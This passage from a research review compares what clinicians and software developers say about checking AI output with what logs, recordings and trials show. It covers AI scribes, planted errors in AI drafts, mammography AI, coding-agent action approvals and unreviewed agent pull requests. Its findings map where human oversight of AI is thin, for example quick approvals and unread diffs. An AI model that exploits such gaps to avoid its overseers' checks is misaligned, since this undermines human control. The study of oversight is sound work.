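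The alert also let clinicians order the follow-up test on the spot when one was needed, so forgetting is a weaker excuse for those who meant to monitor the patient. But a doctor may have wanted the test in two weeks rather than that day, or assumed that a colleague would order it.

Staff physicians did what they had said they would do less often than nurses or medical assistants did. They followed through on 67 of 143 overrides (47%), compared with 49 of 59 (83%) for nurses and 33 of 34 (97%) for medical assistants. The researchers did not adjust for the drugs involved or the reasons chosen, so some groups may have made promises that were easier to keep.

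Follow-ups like this are rare. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reason was again "will monitor as recommended", given for 33% of overrides, or roughly 2,160 times that year. The study measured how often physicians overrode alerts and the reasons they gave, so it can't show whether they did the monitoring.

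Baysari (2019) describes observing doctors as they prescribed on hospital ward rounds, where about half of all drug orders set off at least one alert. The doctors overrode most of the alerts and rarely read them. If the Boston clinicians behaved similarly, some of those who promised to monitor "as recommended" had not read the recommendation.

The reason clinicians give for overriding the computer's advice is the closest thing in this literature to a sign-off that researchers have compared with what the clinicians did later. However, it is a promise about the patient, not a claim to have checked the advice.

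### Two nurses and one check

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. One nurse is checking another's work rather than a computer's advice, but the procedure shows that a completed check may be weak evidence that both nurses looked for an error.

In an independent double-check, each nurse works out the right drug, dose and patient separately. In a primed double-check, the first nurse tells the second something that could influence the answer. For example, the first nurse might hold out the syringe and say "this is 5 ml for bed six", so that the second only has to agree.

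For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. About 1% of the required checks were independent, 92.5% were primed, and 6.5% were incomplete or missing, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, an account by PCHSS, the Australian research partnership behind the study.

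The nurses therefore did almost all the checks that the hospital asked for, but almost never did them independently, which is what is supposed to make a second check worthwhile. An auditor would find about 93% compliance by counting all completed double-checks, but 1% by counting only independent ones. This gap doesn't mean that nurses lied, because a nurse who signs after a primed check has taken part in a check.

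Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors among doses that required a double-check. This result mostly concerns primed checks, because the sample included only about 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work. The comparison group for the primed checks was also fairly small, at around 230 doses with no complete check, and nurses may have skipped the second check when the dose seemed simple.

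When nurses double-checked a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower (plausible range 5% to 46%). Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion have a specific doubt and listen to the answer, or nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general. The observers couldn't separate these explanations, but either would fit the idea that double-checks are more useful when nurses have a reason for them than when they do them only because a form requires it.

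A randomised simulation published in March 2026 has since tested directly whether two checkers' lapses are independent, using 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and errors planted among the medicines. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently found 77.7%. If the two nurses' lapses had been unrelated, the pairs should have found about 89%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience found more errors in pairs than alone. Less experienced nurses did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than as the only one, which looks like the social loafing that may have affected Skitka's pairs of students.

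Double-checks also take a lot of time. On the children's wards each took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses, which helps explain why nurses take shortcuts. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks when they were interrupted, short of time, unable to find a colleague, or convinced that the risk was low. Observers in different hospitals have seen nurses perform from about half to nearly all of the required checks.

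Zhao and colleagues also note that studies often measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, not whether the check was independent. A hospital that raises its documented rate from 80% to 95% may have got more nurses to sign without changing how many errors they find.

### Which studies measured both sides

| Study | Stated checking | Observed behaviour | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
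| Adams and colleagues | How often clinicians said they followed guidelines | Charts, bills, prescriptions, actors posing as patients | Yes, but without automation |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | None; opinions of the program only | Recall decisions, but not how readers searched | No |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2005) | Comments while reading and afterwards | Filmed use of the program | Partly, without counts |
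| Lyell | None | Reference entries opened, viewing time, errors | No, observed only |
| Slight and colleagues | Reason recorded at the alert | Tests and dose changes in the chart | Yes, but for treating the patient, not checking the alert |
| Alanazi and colleagues | Reason recorded at the alert | Overrides only | No, stated only |
| Westbrook and colleagues | None | Double-checks and errors seen by observers | No, and without automation |

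None of these studies compared clinicians' own accounts of how they had checked a computer's advice with a log of what they did. Doctors working without software overstate how well they follow guidelines, and students using prescribing software look up fewer drugs, but nobody asked the students about their checking. Doctors may well overstate how well they check the software too, but these findings don't show by how much.

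Lyell's simulation could have supplied one with little extra work. The system already recorded which entries each student opened, so the experimenter only needed to ask students at the end of each case which drugs they had looked up. Manzey and colleagues had already asked their students a similar question. The clinical studies of this period don't show whether doctors would misremember whether they had checked a drug reference, as a few of those students did with a gauge.

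## Clinicians who review AI readings and AI-written text, 2022 to 2026

Lyell's medical students wrote their own prescriptions, and the software interrupted only when it detected a problem. Generative AI drafts an entire patient reply or consultation note, and the clinician reads it, edits it as needed and approves it.

An alert directs the clinician to one decision, whereas a draft note may contain dozens of statements with nothing to mark the wrong one. The mistake may also be an omission. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Developers reviewing an agent's code face much the same difficulty, as with the billing function that ignored refunds.

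A doctor signing a note has an advantage over many code reviewers because the doctor was present for the conversation and can compare the draft with a memory of it. But reading the draft may alter that memory. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. People who approve drafts often read them before forming a judgement of their own.

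### Patient messages with planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before sending the replies.

The doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or about 2.7 of the four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four. A second summary, from the medical reference service epocrates, says that 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, so one unusually obscure mistake can't explain the average. A doctor could miss an error by sending the draft unchanged or by improving only the wording around it.

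In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These are opinions about the drafts, not claims to have checked them, and a doctor could reasonably hold them because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a draft with an error is safe only if the doctor catches the error, and these doctors mostly didn't. They may have thought the drafts were safe because they overestimated how well they reviewed them.

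Every doctor worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing from scratch. Doctors in a clinic can also ignore a poor draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. Many of those clinicians felt that the drafts had lightened their work, though measured time savings were inconsistent.

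Editing an AI draft doesn't necessarily improve it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an experimental system called g-AMIE conducted simulated consultations and drafted a note and a message to the patient, which a primary care doctor then edited and approved. The doctors accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They often edited the notes, mostly to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. The drafts may have left little room for improvement, but the edits still aren't evidence that the doctors caught any errors.

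### What clinicians say about reviewing notes, and what the logs record

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician signs. The signature is supposed to be a safeguard against errors, so it matters how many drafts contain them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and 618 remained. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record would have supplied, the error rate was 24.8%. The share of sampled notes that contained a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how the audit defined failure.

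Doctors found fewer faults when they judged AI drafts of their own notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis rated 356 drafts. They found nothing wrong with 68% of them, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. The doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so both figures may be too favourable.

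Clinicians generally say that they review the drafts. Most of the general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* acknowledged that the summaries were not always accurate and described having to review and adjust nearly every one. A junior doctor in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* said, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used." That doctor had seen the tool only in a simulation and so was stating a rule, as the pilots were in their answers about the fire message.

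The largest set of logs comes from Capio, a Swedish healthcare provider. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) started with 376,596 notes and found no recorded edit in 138,196 of them (37%), although the paper's discussion puts the share at about 42%. Two-thirds of the clinicians in the main analysis were general practitioners. Either percentage looks like evidence that the claim to adjust nearly every summary is exaggerated.

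It is weak evidence, partly because the two studies involved different clinicians. The Swedish log also recorded only edits made inside the scribe's window. When staff followed up with users, they heard of some who accepted notes unchanged, some who moved the note into the patient's record and edited it there, and some who discarded the draft and wrote their own. The researchers had no data on which notes reached the record, so they couldn't say how common each pattern was.

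A clinician who signs a draft unchanged may still have read every word, because a correct draft needs no edits. At Davis, 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data had no changes, while doctors found nothing wrong in 68% of the drafts they rated. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that doctors there changed many notes that contained no error.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians in California why they edit the drafts. Twenty-six mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements. Only 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a misheard drug name or a spouse's illness attributed to the patient. A doctor may therefore make many logged edits for style and still miss a wrong dose.

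The kind of edit clinicians make is more informative than the number of edits. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. Correcting an invented statement usually requires deleting words, so in at least half of those notes, either the draft contained no invented statement or the clinician probably left it in.

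### Time spent on a draft

Whether logged time is a better measure of reading than edits depends on when the clock starts. Sanmark and colleagues measured the time between the first edit and the last, which had a median of 93 seconds. By this measure, a doctor who read a note carefully for two minutes and then corrected one word would register almost no time, while one who changed a word, saw another patient and came back to change a second could register half an hour.

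The trend over time is still useful because the same flaws affect early and late notes. Median editing time was 84.0 seconds in clinicians' first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards, while the share of notes without edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. If clinicians had grown steadily more careless as they got used to the scribe, they would probably have spent less time editing and left more notes unedited. However, they may have settled into a routine before the log began, because the provider first gave them about five hours of training.

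Clinicians who answered a survey estimated that a note took them 4.72 minutes with the scribe. That is much longer than the logged editing time, but they were probably counting prescriptions, referrals and other work outside the scribe, so the difference isn't evidence that they inflated their answers. The survey covered time, stress and satisfaction, but not how thoroughly they had checked the drafts. So even this study, which had questionnaires and logs for the same people, didn't compare stated with observed checking.

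Other time measurements suggest that clinicians do a fair amount of work on the drafts. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same 164 emergency clinicians and found no significant difference in active editing time (medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes). *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* simulated primary care and found that doctors with an AI scribe typed for 99 seconds instead of 329 but scrolled for 40 seconds instead of 10. The scrolling suggests that they looked over the draft, though Manzey's students showed that people can look at something without taking it in.

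The Swedish scribe makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can move a note into the record. This prevents instant approval, but a clinician can spend the wait doing something else.

### How to tell whether anyone read an unedited note

Suppose a clinic's AI scribe produces 1,000 drafts, 250 of them contain an error worth correcting, and clinicians leave 400 unedited. If they read everything and catch every error, all 400 come from the 750 sound drafts. If they approve 400 at random without reading them, about 100 of those contain an error. The edit log would show 400 unedited drafts in both cases.

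An auditor could distinguish them by comparing a sample of the unedited notes with recordings of the consultations. An error rate near 25% would mean that the clinicians' decisions to leave notes unedited were unrelated to whether the notes were right. A rate near zero would suggest that they were reading the notes, unless they were just leaving notes from straightforward visits unedited, where the scribe makes fewer mistakes. The Swedish scribe keeps no audio, so the audit would need a separate recording and the patient's consent.

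*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that a very small group of clinicians accepted drafts with almost no change, while a larger group edited so extensively that they had probably restructured whole drafts. If a quarter of drafts need correcting, the chance that 20 in a row need nothing is about 0.3%, so a clinician who changes none of the 20 almost certainly missed something. If only 5.3% need correcting, the chance is about 34%. A manager therefore needs to know the AI scribe's error rate to judge how suspicious a run of unedited notes is.

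*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had clinicians audit their own AI notes for safety, and compared their estimates of their time with system logs. The logs are an outside check on the time estimates, but the audits won't settle whether clinicians catch errors in the notes, because a clinician who overlooked an error when signing may well overlook it again.

### Wrong advice from a language model

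Messages and notes test doctors' reviewing only indirectly, because much of the text is routine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a harder task, diagnosis. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

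Doctors given advice without planted errors scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time when the advice had no planted errors and 76.1% of the time when it did.

Those averages cover all six cases, including three in which the advice was sound. If the advice did no harm in those three, the adjusted drop in the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was presumably larger among doctors who read the advice.

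Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI. If doctors on their own would have scored 73%, the sound advice raised their scores by 12 points and the flawed advice had no effect on average. If they would have scored 84%, the flawed advice caused nearly all of the drop. In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the improvement. Some of the harm from bad advice may therefore be the loss of help that good advice would have given.

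The trial also can't show whether 20 hours of training made the doctors more sceptical, because all of them had taken the course. It does show that the training didn't fully protect them. The outcomes were accuracy scores, which don't measure how much the doctors checked.

### Where readers look when AI marks the image

Radiologists had already shown a similar weakness in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The 27 radiologists believed they were using a new AI product. The review reports that when the suggested category for a mammogram was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

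Like the older studies of mammogram prompts, these figures don't show how readers searched the image, but an eye tracker can. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) used one to examine how boxes drawn on chest X-rays affect a radiologist's search. They chose 120 images with a single nodule or mass and 60 without, and set the boxes to be right 80% of the time for both kinds. The display therefore failed to mark the abnormality in about 24 images, and a gaze record could show whether the reader looked at it. This was a pilot with only three radiologists, too few to establish how radiologists in general behave.

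In a study of dental X-rays, *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, readers looked at the image for about 54 seconds with AI support and 49 seconds without it, not a significant difference. They spent more time on the software's controls and lists (5.5 seconds, up from 2.3). So they didn't obviously rely on the AI to search the image for them. But total viewing time doesn't show where they looked. They could have spent more time inside the areas the AI marked and less time elsewhere.

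### How screening can improve when readers are biased

Although AI advice can badly mislead experienced radiologists, the largest randomised trial found that screening with AI missed fewer cancers than screening without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of this Swedish trial, MASAI, which assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it (Lund University).

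| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, along with a 44% cut in reading workload. The radiologists in the AI group cleared the same share of healthy women as those working without AI, so they didn't find more cancers simply by recalling more women.

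The detection share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared later. With AI, these rates give 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the later cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share would still have been 78.4%, so the extra detections alone account for about two-thirds of the increase in detection share. The increase would be less impressive if many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. The panel thinks this unlikely, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The 12% fall in later cancers was not statistically significant, but AI-supported screening met the trial's criterion for being no worse on that measure.

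None of this means that the Swedish radiologists were immune to automation bias. A reader may become worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses and still find more cancers overall. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI marks, G the increase in the reader's detection rate for those cancers, and L the fall in the rate for the cancers it leaves unmarked. The reader does better with the AI when

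m × G > (1 − m) × L

The figures below are invented, except for the 64% for a reader working alone, which matches the rate for first readers in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study.

| Cancers detected | Reader alone | Reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Those the AI marks | 67.5% | 85% |
| Those the AI leaves unmarked | 50% | 30% |
| All, if the AI marks 80% of cancers | 64% | 74% |
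| All, if the AI marks a third of cancers | 56% | 48% |

This reader is badly biased, and misses 70% of unmarked cancers instead of half. When the AI marks 80% of cancers, the bias lowers the overall detection rate by four percentage points, while the marks raise it by 14. When the AI marks only a third, the same reader with the same habits finds fewer cancers with the AI than without it. Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 test set was like the second case, because the program had correctly marked only 10 of its 30 cancers. Experiments that include an unusually large share of errors can show how strong the bias is, but they can't be used to predict how many cancers a screening programme will miss.

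The risk score probably helped too. In the Danish study, one reader found 63.7% of cancers and two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, found 73.9%, so a second opinion added about ten percentage points. A second opinion helps most where cancer is most likely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that MASAI kept the second reader for high-risk mammograms and saved time by using one reader for the others. But a cancer with a low score then gets only one reader, who may be less alert because the software found nothing. MASAI compared outcomes for women and didn't test individual readers on the AI's mistakes, so it can't show how often this happened.

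Hospitals can also keep the AI from influencing the first reading. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, which the same paper describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found that this worked better than conventional reading, though it still required both radiologists to read every case.

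People who check an AI's work can reject correct advice as well as accept wrong advice. An August 2026 article in the trade magazine Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human checker made results worse in cases where the AI alone was better than people. One proposed reason is that experts tend to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. A clinician who rejects a correct reading may have checked it carefully, and could describe that check accurately.

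## What developers report about checking AI code and what usage records show, 2022 to 2026

Clinicians usually check an AI-drafted note once, just before they sign it. A developer using a coding agent can check its work at several points during a task, and may be thorough at one and careless at another. A developer's claim to check what the agent does is therefore harder to test than a clinician's claim to have read a note before signing it.

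### Where a developer can check an agent

Many agents start by proposing a plan, which the developer can correct before the agent writes any code. As it works, the agent may ask permission to take a step such as running a command or opening a file. Agreeing to such a request is action approval. Afterwards the developer can run tests and read the changed lines, usually in a diff, which shows what the agent added and removed. On most shared projects, the change then goes into a pull request, a proposal that waits for review until someone merges it into the main code. On GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, reviewers can comment on a pull request, approve it or request changes.

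| Point of checking | What the developer can catch there | What usually stays on record |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A misunderstood task, a poor design | The conversation with the agent, if someone saves it |
| Requested action | A harmful command, access to private data | A click, or a setting that approves automatically |
| Changed lines | Faulty or unnecessary code | Often only that the developer kept the change |
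| Tests | Wrong behaviour that a test covers | The run and its result |
| Pull request | Whatever the earlier checks missed | Comments, approvals, times, the account that merged |

Reading every line of a diff doesn't make up for failing to check the agent's commands and file access. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

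Most of the public evidence comes from pull requests, because anyone can look up those of an open-source project. If a developer reads and tests all of an agent's code in an editor, then opens a pull request and merges it a minute later, the record on GitHub looks the same as if the developer had merged the code unread.

### What developers say about reading the code

The most quoted figures come from an October 2025 survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. According to *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

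The 52% of developers who don't always check AI code include anyone who checks nine changes out of ten. The survey therefore doesn't support the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, which says nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code". The contrast between 96% and 48% is also less damning than it looks, because the 96% who don't "fully" trust the code include anyone who trusts it almost completely and may sensibly skip the check on a trivial change.

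Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. ITPro also mentions a survey by another company, Cloudsmith, in which 67% of developers said they actively reviewed code before deploying it. Some of the 19-point difference from Sonar's figure may come from surveying different people, but "actively review" is easier to agree to than "always check", and developers have more chances to review code before deployment than before a commit.

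Sonar's respondents also gave reasons why developers might check AI code less thoroughly. Among them, 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring findings in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. ("Vibe coding" means trusting the AI and largely ignoring the code.) They watched 13 experienced developers work with agents, surveyed 99 others, and concluded that such developers "validate all agentic outputs".

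The observations support a narrower claim. Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three let the agent drive the implementation and didn't necessarily read its code, though they watched its decisions closely and tried out the program. The last wrote his own code and used the agent for explanations. Huang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that experienced developers "may not always read agent-generated code".

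The three developers who didn't necessarily read the code were all working on unfamiliar tasks, while the paper describes the nine who reviewed everything as working within their expertise. Running the program may well be the better check for someone who would struggle to find faults by reading the code. But developers tend to use agents for help with things they don't know, so they may be least likely to read the code on tasks where agents do most of the work.

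In each 45-minute observation, the developer thought aloud on a video call while researchers asked questions. Like the pilots Berman watched from the jump seat, these developers probably took more care than usual.

In the survey, researchers asked the 99 developers about matters such as their priorities, their prompts and how often they had to modify the agent's code, which was about half the time on average. Some volunteered that they checked closely, including one who would "read every line of code before accepting". But none of the listed questions covered how often respondents read the code, so the survey doesn't show how common that habit is. The researchers also recruited respondents through GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6% of the people they contacted responded.

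### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 105 (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The survey also asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Of the 105 careful code reviewers, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 67% among the other respondents, and the difference was not statistically significant.

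Both answers are self-reports, and the same person can truthfully give both. They are therefore evidence that developers take uneven care over an agent's work, but not that they misdescribe how they check it. If anything, the number who admitted to an unflattering habit suggests that they weren't just giving the answer expected of them.

The share of respondents who often approved "at least one type" of action without close review is high partly because the question covered seven types. For single types, the share ranged from 21% for sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. If people's answers for the seven types were unrelated, at least 81% of respondents would have often approved one or more types without close review (1 − 0.79⁷, using the lowest share, 21%, for every type). Only 64% of the full sample did, so the quick approvals must be concentrated among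 some respondents, who often approve several types this way.

Quick approval isn't always a mistake. A developer who has seen an agent run the same harmless command fifty times has little reason to study it again. Agents also differ in which actions require approval, and the survey had no question about whether respondents had lists of pre-approved safe commands.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy more often approved the remaining requests without close review. This link appeared in 48 of the 77 combinations of task and action they tested. Developers who inspected diffs less often approved four of the action types without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The study found no such link for the overall habit of careful code review.

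Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Part of it may reflect a difference in candour, since developers who follow such news may also be quicker to recognise their own careless approvals, but a survey can't separate candour from behaviour.

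In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an analysis of its users' sessions. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, records from millions of sessions showed that experienced users turned on automatic approval of the agent's steps more often than newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

An interruption is good evidence that someone was watching at that moment. So experienced users may have moved from checking each request to following the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That would fit the survey, in which 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

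Automatic approval itself could explain part of the rise in interruptions, though. Developers who approve each step by hand can stop the agent by refusing a request, but with automatic approval there may be no request to refuse, so interrupting is the main way left to stop it. Experienced users may also give agents longer and harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. And if a session has no interruptions, the developer may have watched throughout and seen nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

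### Developers' accounts beside their screen recordings

Few studies have both developers' accounts of their checking and a record of them at work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, collected both in a randomised trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and recorded their screens.

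Afterwards, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The researchers also labelled the developers' activity in the recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

The 75% is a share of developers and the 9% is a share of time, so the two can't be compared directly. The average task took two hours, and 9% of that is about 11 minutes, which is plenty of time to read 50 lines of code but very little for 1,000. Developers may also have read some of the code while testing or debugging, which was labeled separately. Without knowing how much code the AI wrote in each task, we can't tell whether 11 minutes was enough.

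Developers in the trial seem to have at least judged the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and all said they needed to modify its code. Most projects had strict standards, and another developer typically reviewed the result. An earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, then mainly a code-completion tool, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. That is about twice the share in METR's recordings, but the tools, tasks and definitions all differed.

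The published paper reports only the two averages, but the recordings might still allow a proper test. A researcher could take each block of code that a developer accepted, check whether all of it had appeared on the screen and for how long, and compare the result with that developer's answer.

The trial is better known for showing that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI actually increased the time by 19%.

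The measured slowdown also rests on developers' own reports. They recorded how long each task took, and the researchers compared the tasks done with and without AI. The developers could report the length of individual tasks fairly well, but they badly misjudged AI's overall effect. Their estimate afterward had hardly changed from their prediction beforehand, so it may have reflected what they expected AI to do more than what they remembered. Academic and industry experts, who had only a description of the study, predicted that AI would reduce task time by 38% to 39%.

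This is a reason not to rely on developers' general impressions of their own work, but it isn't evidence that they exaggerate their checking. To judge whether AI saved time, a developer has to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it, which is much harder than recalling whether they read a function an hour ago. The slowdown was also measured among developers who knew their code unusually well, and the finding is dated because they mostly used models from early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since then.

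Developers overrated their tools even before agents existed. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment from around 2022 in which 24 programmers preferred having Copilot, although they did about as well and as fast without it.

### Pull requests with no recorded review

Public repositories offer far larger samples than any trial. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human involvement.

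In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Much open-source work apparently gets no visible human review, whether an agent or a human wrote it.

People's comments did differ in content. Ordinary review comments made up 94% of people's comments on human-written pull requests and 66% of those on agent-written ones. Another 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. A person could write such an instruction after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all. The same is true of ordinary comments, which include remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

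Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not identify silent approvals, and they warn that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace. They also do not mention limiting the count to pull requests that projects accepted. A pull request that everyone ignores does no harm, so the number of pull requests merged without a check is more worrying.

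*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 pull requests from agents (almost all from Devin) with 953 from people in five repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. The projects merged nearly all of the approved pull requests. When nobody else had approved, they merged 61% of the human pull requests but only 12% of the agents'.

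From these figures, about 19% of the merged agent changes in these projects had no outside approval, compared with about 36% of the merged human changes. Part of the reason for the difference is that human authors often have permission to merge their own work. In one repository, people other than the author approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but the project merged 152.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards the level for human pull requests, about 14%.

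| Study | Measure | Agents' pull requests | Humans' pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Visible human involvement, in projects with both kinds | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Merged despite having no outside approval | 12% | 61% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No human review, among those merged by early 2026 | Falling towards 14% | About 14% |

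The amount of review reported varies widely, partly because the studies cover different projects and partly because they count different things. For example, a comment from "another account" could come from a bot. But none of these comparisons shows people neglecting agents' code much more than they neglect each other's.

Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether researchers count the developer who set the agent to work as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agent pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Both choices are defensible, because the developer is reading code that somebody else wrote but can also be seen as checking their own work.

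### Whether reviewers become less careful

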